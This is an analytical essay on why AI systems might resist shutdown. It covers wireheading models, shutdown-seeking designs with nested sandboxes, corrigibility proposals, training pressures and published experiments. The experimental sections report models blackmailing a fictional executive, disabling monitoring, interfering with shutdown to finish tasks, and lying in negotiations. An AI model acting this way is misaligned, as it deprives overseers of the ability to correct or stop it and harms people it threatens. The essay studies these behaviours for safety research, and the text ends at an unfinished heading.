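The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box works to use it. Let P be the probability that it works, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1, and let r be the average reward that the agent would otherwise get in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5, and 91% if r is 0.9.

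Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which this agent can die, because the environment can replace its program with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. Until it is replaced, the original program gets the maximum reward at every step, so its total reward is a count of the steps it survives. A survival agent maximises the same count.

Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead and faces a 0.1% risk of replacement at each step. It expects a total reward of about 632, or about 787 if it can halve the risk. It may lose no reward by doing so, because the box supplies the full reward whatever else the agent does. In that case, c is close to zero in the break-even model. No other agent's reward counts towards its own, so s is zero as well, and even a slight danger justifies some defence.

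It would also be well placed to defend itself. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but note that this agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because it alters only the reward. The goal-seeking agent, by contrast, has to replace what it sees. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the box.

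An AI that already has everything it wants may therefore still be very active in the world, because it could lose what it has. Whether that endangers anyone depends on how it protects itself, since it could hide or negotiate without hurting people. However, Ring and Orseau offer most of their claims as "arguments" rather than proofs, and the exact match with a survival agent applies only to the special case where the agent already knows how its environment works.

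The range of rewards also matters. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the best the box can supply is an endless series of zeros, and death is also worth zero in the model of Martin and colleagues. A wireheading agent would then be indifferent between receiving the maximum reward forever and dying. It would still be worse off if people took away the box and left the agent running, because it would then expect negative rewards. It could avoid those by guarding the box or by dying.

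Designers could try to prevent wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent value states of the world as its own model describes them, rather than its raw inputs. The agent then gains nothing it values by faking an input. The model has to be accurate, and the paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. But preventing wireheading would still leave the agent with a reason to survive, though a different one. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would have aims in the world beyond its inputs, and a shutdown would interrupt them.

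Ring and Orseau prefer the knowledge-seeking agent, which behaves as its designers intended but still has to protect itself to learn. Novelty-seeking can produce similar behaviour in much simpler systems. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in video games, even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning was too familiar to offer much novelty.

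### An AI whose only goal is to be switched off

If almost any goal gives an AI some reason to stay on, designers could instead give it the goal of being shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs with this as their only final goal. People would get useful work out of such an AI by blocking its access to the off switch until it had finished its tasks.

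One of their examples concerns an AI that might learn to hack. Its designers lock the shutdown button in a safe that anyone who can break certain codes can open, and they offer the AI access in return for work. The AI works as long as it can't break the codes. If it learns how, it opens the safe and switches itself off without using its new skill on anybody else. The goal of being shut down acts as a tripwire, much as Martin and colleagues had suggested.

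Goldstein and Robinson also think the goal of being shut down is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could, for instance, specify that the AI's use of computing power should fall below some threshold, and reward it heavily in training whenever it pressed an off button.

An AI whose goal is to shut itself down would also have less reason to keep checking its work. Bostrom's paperclip counter might go on checking its 32 paperclips indefinitely, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything. It also couldn't easily believe by mistake that it had succeeded, because an agent that is still thinking can tell that it still exists, a point Goldstein and Robinson borrow from Descartes. They admit that the AI might take excessive precautions before shutting down, especially if it thought it might not get a second attempt.

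The proposal still depends on training the right goal into the system. The AI might value pressing the button instead of being off, and then disable the mechanism so it could press the button forever. It might want to shut down as many times as possible, which would require people to keep restarting it. Or it might stay on to collect rewards for steps towards shutdown, the failure *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes. Goldstein and Robinson mention Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible way to embed the goal more deeply.

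### Getting switched off by threatening people

Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors raised a different problem in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. They worried that an AI that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. People normally deal with a misbehaving AI by shutting it down, so the more alarmingly this AI behaved, the sooner it might get what it wanted.

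Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows the AI's environment is hard to design, not that the idea fails. If an AI that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its operators can switch it off, learn from the episode and build a better version. They could also discourage misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which would leave the AI on but cut its computing power until it could do almost nothing.

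Suppose the AI wants to be switched off as soon as possible. Finishing its task would get it switched off in ten hours, but making a frightening threat would get it switched off in one. If its operators instead took a hundred hours to shut it down after any threat, it would be switched off sooner by doing the task.

The slow shutdown works only if the operators would really carry it out. If the AI had arranged for something terrible to happen unless it was off by noon, slowing it down would not stop the plan, and the operators would want to switch it off at once. An AI that foresaw this would not expect its shutdown to take a hundred hours. Goldstein and Robinson say elsewhere that if people caught the AI trying to disempower them, they could always let it shut down immediately. That would end the immediate danger, but it would also give the AI a reason to make threats. The slow shutdown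 looks adequate for an AI that produces disturbing pictures but much less so for a superintelligence, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that designing safe surroundings for one may be impossible.

They also consider whether the AI might build helpers that don't want to shut down. They expect it to make its helpers safe because, like human designers, it would worry about a helper learning the wrong goal. This gives it a reason to avoid helpers that might prevent its shutdown, but it has no reason to care what a helper does to people after the AI is off.

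### A safety valve with two walls

Conitzer develops the proposal into a failsafe that designers could add to other safety measures. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and if it can't achieve that, its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, fast off button just outside it.

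The aim is for every dangerous ability to open the inner sandbox before the AI can use that ability for anything else. Designers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits, and tell the AI about the page. If they worry about manipulation, they could set puzzles about how people think that are easier than manipulating a person.

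Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, given four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them to show where the scheme could fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities may jump so far from one model to the next that nobody tests the level in between. An AI with older instructions to finish every task might delay its shutdown and make major changes to the world in the meantime. And a company whose AI keeps switching itself off may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does some work.

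People might depend on an AI for years before it solves the puzzle and shuts itself down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

### Between seeking shutdown and resisting it

Most designers would prefer an AI that tried neither to prevent nor to cause its own shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, adds that it should pursue its other goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even to their own detriment.

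Soares and his colleagues proposed making an agent value being shut down exactly as much as continuing to run. Suppose an agent expects a value of 60 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 10 if somebody does. Adding a bonus of 50 when the button is pressed makes it indifferent. If it then finds a better way to work and expects 70 when nobody presses the button, the bonus has to rise to 60, or the agent will start to protect itself. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be much harder to train an AI to keep this balance than to train one that simply wants to be shut down.

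Mao's *Existential Indifference* (2026) tries to avoid the balancing act by leaving survival out of the agent's values. Such an agent can still protect itself to achieve its goal, as in the earlier theorem-prover example, so Mao relies on the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint to keep the agent's own existence out of its planning.

Mao stresses that the constraint is a prohibition, not a preference, because a strong enough reason can outweigh a preference. The theorem-prover could work out that shutdown would mean sixty fewer theorems only by comparing a future in which it keeps running with one in which it doesn't, and the constraint forbids that comparison.

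Mao admits that a capable agent could get round the constraint by describing the same thing differently, for example as "task continuity". The theorem-prover could ask how many theorems its data centre would prove after a power cut, and so calculate the same loss without referring to itself. Mao suggests that the constraint might instead cover anything that varies with the agent's operation, however it is described. That could forbid far too much. For example, an AI that ran a power grid might draw its own electricity from it, so every plan to keep a hospital supplied with power would also keep the AI running. Mao leaves this problem open, as well as whether the constraint would last if the AI modified itself.

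The constraint also conflicts with the paper's main example, an AI that preserves and expands human knowledge. Mao says this AI would support a more capable successor but might resist an unjustified shutdown, because it would serve its goal better by continuing to run. To judge that, it has to compare futures with and without itself, which the constraint rules out. If the AI can make this comparison, it still has instrumental reasons to survive. Otherwise, Mao has assumed those reasons away, because the paper doesn't explain how to build a capable planner that would never work them out.

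Mao's other measures have a clearer effect. Rewarding each task separately would give the agent no reason to care about anything after the current one. Rewarding it for being replaceable would make it more willing to hand over to a better system. In the break-even model, the first measure lowers V and the second increases what the agent loses by resisting. But an agent that slightly valued its own existence might respond in the same way as an indifferent one, because the measures work through short tasks and a reward for stepping aside. The second measure also brings back the balancing problem, since too large a reward would make the agent seek replacement.

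The paper's experiments examine only what models write. Mao scored 600 short self-descriptions from six models for features such as mentions of the model's own future. Mao also told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that it would cease to exist in a year with no successor, and 52 of its 100 replies contained none of the future-oriented language that the scoring program looked for. This is weak evidence of indifference, because anyone who had just lost their future would probably write less about it.

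Mao also trained a small open model on 500 passages expressing acceptance of one's own end, and all five measures moved towards indifference. As a check, Mao trained the same model on 500 passages about wanting to persist and grow. One measure of attachment to goals should have risen, but it still fell, from 0.95 to 0.82. Mao attributes this to the measure picking up purposeful language of any kind, which makes it a poor guide to a model's preference for continuing to exist.

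Mao accepts that such scores can't distinguish an AI with no wish to continue from one that has learned not to express that wish. Mao describes, but did not run, a more demanding test that would give the AI the means to prevent its own shutdown without forbidding it to use them. The result could still be ambiguous, because an AI that fits Mao's definition might keep itself running to finish its work.

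## Which goals training is likely to produce

Training can favour some goals over others even if nobody controls which goals it gives an AI, just as shots from a rifle with a bent sight miss the bullseye but still cluster in one part of the board. Both sides of the dispute start from the claim that nobody has this control, and both then treat the goals as if they could be anything.

### Does the argument prove too much?

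In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that the book's argument proves too much. He takes its core to be that we can infer little from a mind's origins about what it will want later, and that most goals a powerful AI could have would lead it to kill us.

Hanson points out that this reasoning isn't specific to AI. Our descendants will change too, through culture if not through genes. By the same logic, we should expect any large group of changed descendants to kill everyone weaker, and we should prevent such a group from existing. Hanson instead doubts the premises. He thinks we can probably learn something about what a mind will want from how it was trained, and that happy minds may not be rare. He also doubts that people can influence AIs only at the start, since people might spend a long time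 watching how AIs behave and rewarding what they like.

In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, someone whom Hanson addressed as an author of the book replied by analogy that an engineer who understands an engine may improve its design without breaking it, but random changes to the blueprint will make it fail. Hanson answered that the book doesn't discuss such informed changes, and asked whether they are easier to make in human descendants than in AIs. Another commenter said that human values drift in directions people would partly endorse on reflection, while an AI's goals come out of training without any such link.

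These replies identify a real difference between children and AIs. Children inherit almost the whole design of their parents' brains, so many human wants persist even when culture changes greatly. An AI gets from us only what it can learn from our writing and feedback. But this difference answers Hanson only if writing and feedback pass on very little, and a lack of control doesn't show that they do.

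One reader defended a weaker version of the book's claim, that we can't reliably predict the details of what a mind will want. Knowing our ancestors' dietary needs would not have told anyone that we would prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt. Hanson replied that if we could predict the broad features, we could build AIs whose broad values we liked. Being able to predict something doesn't always let us control it, as with the weather. But engineers choose an AI's training data and rewards, so the better they can predict the results, the more they can influence them.

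Falk Lieder, commenting on a forum copy of Hanson's review, argues that even the well-known cases where evolved drives missed their target were predictable. An animal needs some way to detect that it has achieved an important subgoal, such as eating energy-rich food. The detector checks only a few features, with limited precision, and evolution tunes it to the distinctions that mattered at the time. Something new that shares those features, such as a calorie-free sweetener, will also trigger it. Erich Grunewald replied that this may explain ice cream but doesn't explain peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. We might therefore be able to predict that a trained mind will have unintended goals without being able to predict which ones.

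Evolution favours reproduction, yet it has produced some people who retreat from the world to live as monks or nuns and have no children. Training might similarly produce a withdrawn AI, but monks and nuns are uncommon, and they still consume resources such as food.

We can also apply Lieder's reasoning to survival by asking whether an AI's success depends on staying switched on. An animal's success has always depended on staying alive, but for an AI the answer varies from one stage of training to the next.

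### What human writing teaches

Engineers first train a language model by giving it the opening of a document and adjusting its weights so that it predicts the continuation better. To predict what a character in a story will do next, the model has to represent what that character believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, argues that the model learns many characters in this way, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

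One piece of evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests. The models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code has no obvious connection to these desires, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour didn't develop, because supplying the code no longer suggested a malicious character.

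Another example bears on the claim that an AI's goals could be anything. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model took the goal from the text it was first trained on rather than producing a random one.

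Most people want to live, and their writing reflects it, so imitating that writing makes a model more likely to want to survive, possibly as a final goal. Fictional AIs such as the Terminator set a bad example, and Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off among the traits that rarely appear in fiction. But human writing is also full of friendship, duty and love. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that models represent the Assistant as close to helpful, professional human characters. If a model can absorb the fear of death from novels, it can presumably absorb some affection too.

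On this account, the dangerous traits would also be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An AI that resented people might be a serious threat, but it would not be indifferent to them.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Some people picture the underlying model as an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, for inscrutable reasons of its own. Others compare the model to a computer that merely runs a simulation of the Assistant. If the alien picture is right, the Assistant's feelings about people and about shutdown are little evidence of the model's own goals. Studies of models' inner workings favour the simulation picture, but they may be biased, because researchers might find it easier to recognise concepts that a model learned from human text than concepts it developed later.

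### Training a character that accepts shutdown

Marks and colleagues recommend that developers write stories about AIs that behave admirably, which fiction lacks, and mix them into the training text. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to this text improved the assistant's behavior and adding descriptions of malign AIs worsened it. Marks and colleagues also see Claude's "constitution", a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, as an attempt to create a new type of AI for the model to imitate.

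This kind of training can favour both acceptance of shutdown and care for people, but it can also teach a model to pretend. For example, developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential could reward it for claiming not to know them. Marks and colleagues expect this would make the model become a character that is more willing to lie, so they would rather reward it for saying that it can't share them. Similarly, a model that has learned from stories that everyone dreads death might, if trained to answer calmly about shutdown, become a character that hides its dread.

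Successfully training an AI to care about people can also give it a reason to protect its goals from change, even if it doesn't mind being switched off. Marks and colleagues say that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it also won't want its developers to retrain it to answer them.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave a more radical reason for doubt. A capable AI that knows it is in training will behave well whatever its goals are, to keep training from changing them. AIs with very different final goals would then earn the same reward, so training could not favour one goal over another. If this is right, we can't infer an AI's final goals from its good behaviour or its apparent acceptance of shutdown.

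The commenter's reasoning applies only once the AI has goals that extend beyond its training and can scheme to achieve them. Training can shape the model's goals for a long time before that point. So it matters whether the model develops its character before its ability to scheme, and whether later training preserves that character.

### Reward for finishing long tasks

Developers also reward models for completing work. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, with a 0.1% risk at each step that something stops the system. The system has about a 37% chance of finishing. If it halves the risk by learning to avoid commands that might crash its own computer, that chance rises to about 61%. On a ten-step task, the same habit raises the chance only from 99.0% to 99.5%. Training on longer tasks therefore more strongly reinforces habits that keep the system running.

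Training can reinforce only habits that affect reward during training. If crashes are the only interruptions, the system learns to avoid crashes, and it may or may not also try to stop people from switching it off. If developers also interrupt it and give it full reward for stopping immediately, they train it to accept shutdown instead.

This pressure mainly makes survival useful as a means to other goals, but a flawed reward could make it a goal in itself, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes. That argument and the calculation above are theoretical, and neither shows how often training has this effect.

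Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks favours care for people only when the task requires it. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, despite any concern for others it had learned elsewhere.

### Discarding systems that do nothing

A company has little use for a model that sits idle. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a learned system would be "severely unfit and soon die out" if it didn't do what people want. This selection changes which systems remain, though it doesn't favour survival directly.

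Suppose training could produce 1,000 systems, of which 900 are idle, 80 are active and accept shutdown, and 20 are active and would resist it. Only 2% would resist shutdown, but once developers discard the idle systems, that share rises to 20%. If developers also test for resistance and catch 18 of the 20 that would resist, they keep 82 systems, of which two, or about 2.4%, would resist.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the tests, and the two resisters that pass may be the ones best at hiding their resistance. Similarly, developers who reject rude or harmful systems favour behaviour that looks like care, which could come from real care or from good acting.

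### Twenty attempts

Even if most superintelligences would turn out quiet, people would probably build more than one, and each new system would add to the chance that at least one is active. If each of twenty systems independently had a 90% chance of being quiet, the probability that all of them were quiet would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the probability that at least one was active would be about 88%.

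The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful because companies use similar methods and train on similar text. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. If a shared feature of these methods made one system quiet, it would probably make the others quiet too.

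If a very expensive system did nothing, developers would also change their methods to make the next one do something, so each inactive system would make another less likely.

| How the twenty attempts are related | Chance that all are quiet |
|---|---|
| Each is independent, with a 90% chance | 12% |
| All share one cause, so all are quiet or none is | 90% |
| All use one method, which is 80% likely to be a kind that gives quiet systems 99% of the time, and otherwise gives them 54% of the time | 65% |
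| The chance starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point after each quiet system | 1% |

In the third row, each system on its own also has a 90% chance of being quiet, but the shared method raises the chance that all twenty are quiet from 12% to 65%. The last row seems closest to how companies work, because they want a useful system and keep searching after the first failure.

An active system isn't necessarily dangerous, since it might care about people or accept shutdown. The same arithmetic applies to both possibilities. If each system independently had a 90% chance of caring about people, the chance that all twenty did would also be only 12%. Unlike a quiet system, though, a caring superintelligence might help to contain a dangerous one.

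### Survival drives without evolution

Critics have developed the earlier point that animals, unlike AIs, evolved a drive to live. According to Boudry and Friederich, a 2019 article by Zador and LeCun argues that any talk of power-hungry machines projects our own nature onto them.

In an essay in Human Progress, Boudry argues that we expect a clever machine to fear death because, until recently, every agent we knew had evolved. His opening example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. But a chess program doesn't resist being switched off, even one move before checkmate. Boudry also thinks we can imagine an intelligence that understands things but has no overarching aims and strives for nothing.

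Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as the counterexample. In a footnote, he admits that women have an instinct for self-preservation too. The example therefore supports the claim that an intelligent agent need not want to dominate, but it isn't evidence that one could lack a wish to survive.

The chess program is also a weak example because it has no representation of its off switch. And even if natural selection created the fear of death, a model can pick it up from human writing. Boudry accepts something close to this when he attributes chatbots' talk of survival to role-play learned from human text.

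His remedy is to give AIs conditional goals, which they pursue only while they are running and always subject to further instructions. He would add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the AI's reward to zero. This rule deters a reward-maximising AI only to the extent that people can enforce it. Suppose the AI faces a 30% chance of shutdown, after which it would get nothing, and resistance would certainly succeed. If people detect resistance less than 30% of the time, the AI can expect more reward from resisting. An AI whose final goal is to bring about something in the world, rather than to get reward, might not care about the penalty.

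Hendrycks argues that AIs are subject to natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three, since they have different goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy their rivals' successes. Web browsers already show this pattern. Chrome drew users away from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

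Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that behave in ways that spread their own information, whatever they intend. An AI could therefore count as selfish without valuing itself as an end. An AI that breaks the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to get better results for its owner. An AI that persuades its overseers that an off switch makes it less reliable will last longer than one that doesn't. Hendrycks adds that a few careful developers wouldn't solve the problem, because less scrupulous AIs from other developers would outcompete theirs.

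Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. Competition doesn't have to undermine this control. Airlines compete on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aviation, and that breeders can select for aggression if they want it, as an army might.

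Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out what its breeders want and hides its selfishness. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That is a good reply if selfishness means having survival as a final goal. But an AI could hide any goal it expected its makers to remove, in order to protect the goal rather than itself. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so their answer to Hendrycks doesn't address this case.

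Three other scientists have since drawn a similar distinction in an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread in open environments and human control weakens. They say that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the dangerous scenario is further off than they suggest. Both sides agree that AIs that copied themselves without human supervision would be a grave threat.

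Researchers disagree about how safe it is to breed AIs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI would fail in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that breeders selected farm animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, but AI developers are likely to select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control.

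This is the best objection to the comparison with dogs, because a breeder who selected for skill at opening gates would eventually lose some animals. Once escaped AIs were copying themselves freely, selection would favour those that acted as if they wanted to survive for its own sake, though the objection doesn't show that they would actually want this. Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which may justify regulation but isn't evidence about which goals training produces.

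### Indifferent to people but not to itself

Some readers of Hanson's review thought Yudkowsky and Soares contradict themselves in their book by saying that nobody can predict what AIs will want and then predicting that AIs will resist correction. One commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that instrumental convergence would make some instrumental goals predictable even when the final goals are not.

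The same distinction helps to show that, for final goals, a single body of evidence mostly can't make an AI likely to be indifferent to people but likely to care about itself. Human writing conveys both concern for others and the wish to live. If training produced final goals at random, few of them would concern either people or the AI. Rewarding an AI for long tasks might lead it to value continuing to run as an end, but rewarding it for pleasing users might equally lead it to value human approval as an end. An AI that wanted approval would not necessarily want people to flourish, however.

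Indifference to its own survival is less likely in an AI than indifference to human survival, because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of systems don't value people for their own sake and 80% don't value themselves for their own sake. Suppose also that nine in ten of the second group have long unfinished goals and nothing that makes them accept shutdown. Those systems would still have a reason to survive, so only 8% of all systems would be fully indifferent to their own survival. People can be useful too, while the AI relies on them to run power stations and make computer chips. But machines could take over that work, and the AI would still need some running system to pursue its goals.

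The figure of nine in ten is a guess, and it would be lower if character training works. If developers could make half of the systems that lack final care for themselves accept permanent shutdown, at least 40% of all systems would be fully indifferent to their survival. But developers use examples, stories and feedback to try to instil both acceptance of shutdown and care for people. A method that reliably achieved one would probably achieve some of the other, although acceptance of shutdown may be easier to define.

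Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires this training to fail both at making an AI care about people and at making it let us switch it off. Critics who agree that an AI will be indifferent to people, but expect it to let us switch it off, must assume that only the first part of the training fails, unless the AI's goals are short-term or another system would pursue them just as well.

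## What experiments and incidents show about present AI systems

Researchers can tell a language model that someone is about to switch it off and then watch what it does. In such tests, some models have lied, made threats or interfered with the shutdown. At least three explanations fit this behaviour:

- The model values its survival for its own sake.
- The model is protecting a task that the shutdown would interrupt, as the instrumental argument predicts.
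- The model is acting out a familiar kind of story, or has misunderstood what the user wants.

A single episode rarely shows which explanation of an AI system's behaviour is right. Researchers learn more by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

| Change to the test | If the model values survival itself | If it protects a task | If it acts out a story or misunderstands |
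|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on what the scene suggests |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | May still resist | May still resist | Misunderstanding ends |
| The AI has another name, or the scene another framing | Little change | Little change | Possibly a large change |

These predictions are rough, because a model might slightly prefer to survive but care much more about following instructions. Clear instructions would then hide the preference without removing it.

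### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, giving each an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. In the best-known scenario, described in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

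The study tested two possible motives by having models face replacement, a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, both, or neither. Anthropic found that either motive alone could produce harmful behaviour, and that the blackmail stopped when neither was present. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that models sometimes used blackmail when replacement was the only threat, which hinted at an instinct for self-preservation.

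That case is the hardest to explain as protection of a task. If the company's goals still match the AI's, a replacement could presumably carry on the work, so s in the break-even model is close to 1 and the AI has little reason to resist. It might still resist because it expects to do the job better than a replacement would. Or it might be acting out a story, since an affair that comes to light on the day of the shutdown resembles the plot of a thriller.

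Anthropic's researchers now favour the story explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little about acting through tools. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way AIs do in such stories in its original training text.

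They support this with a test in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

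If a model wanted to survive, giving it another name would not obviously weaken that desire, so the effect of the name is good evidence for the story explanation. The effect of the stories is more ambiguous, because they may have changed what the model cares about as well as the part it plays.

Other research supports the task explanation. Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. When the prompts left out this language, scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. Chin describes a similar pattern in tests of OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests when it was strongly instructed to pursue a goal,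 and in less than 1% without those instructions.

Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant refused to misbehave in scenarios similar to the tests. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A near-zero blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has no motive to protect itself. In a follow-up, Anthropic tested for misbehaviour other than blackmail and found agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

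### Shutdown partway through a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, several of which sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why. Its researchers adapted a test from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model works through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model is told that requesting the next problem will trigger a shutdown, which would stop it from handing in its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

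| Version of the test | Share of runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

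The model complied immediately in 7% of runs. The researchers counted everything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the model did not necessarily resist in the other 93%. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its work. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that dealing with the shutdown message was the real challenge.

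OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with shutdown every time, in 500 runs each, when the instructions gave shutdown priority or the task was already complete. The result for completed tasks fits the break-even model, in which an agent with nothing left to achieve (V = 0) has no reason to resist shutdown. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist.

An agent that wanted to survive should have resisted most when warned that it would be wiped and replaced. But a model may not have believed the warning, and 1,000 runs can't rule out rare resistance. If a model resisted in 0.3% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. Google DeepMind's researchers say their results leave room for a mild preference for survival.

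Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance to shutdown remained. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, it worked less well than their own wording. Chin adds that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. One would expect this from models with some regard for their own survival, but it also fits the explanation that models resist in order to finish their task, because a permanent shutdown removes any chance of finishing later.

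A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that clear instructions don't make the instrumental reasoning go away. In the reader's view, the model still reasons that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives priority to an explicit instruction. The reader argued that people can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and expected more training on long tasks to strengthen this reasoning. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task from one that training has given a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the experiment was evidence only of the first. The reader answered that the same reasoning would produce the general tendency once a model recognised how many tasks it applies to.

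They largely agree about what happened in the test. Gemini seems to have protected a task because it thought the user wanted the answers, so both misunderstanding and task protection contributed to its behavior. They still disagree about whether clear instructions will be enough for a more capable model with longer tasks.

### Simulated death

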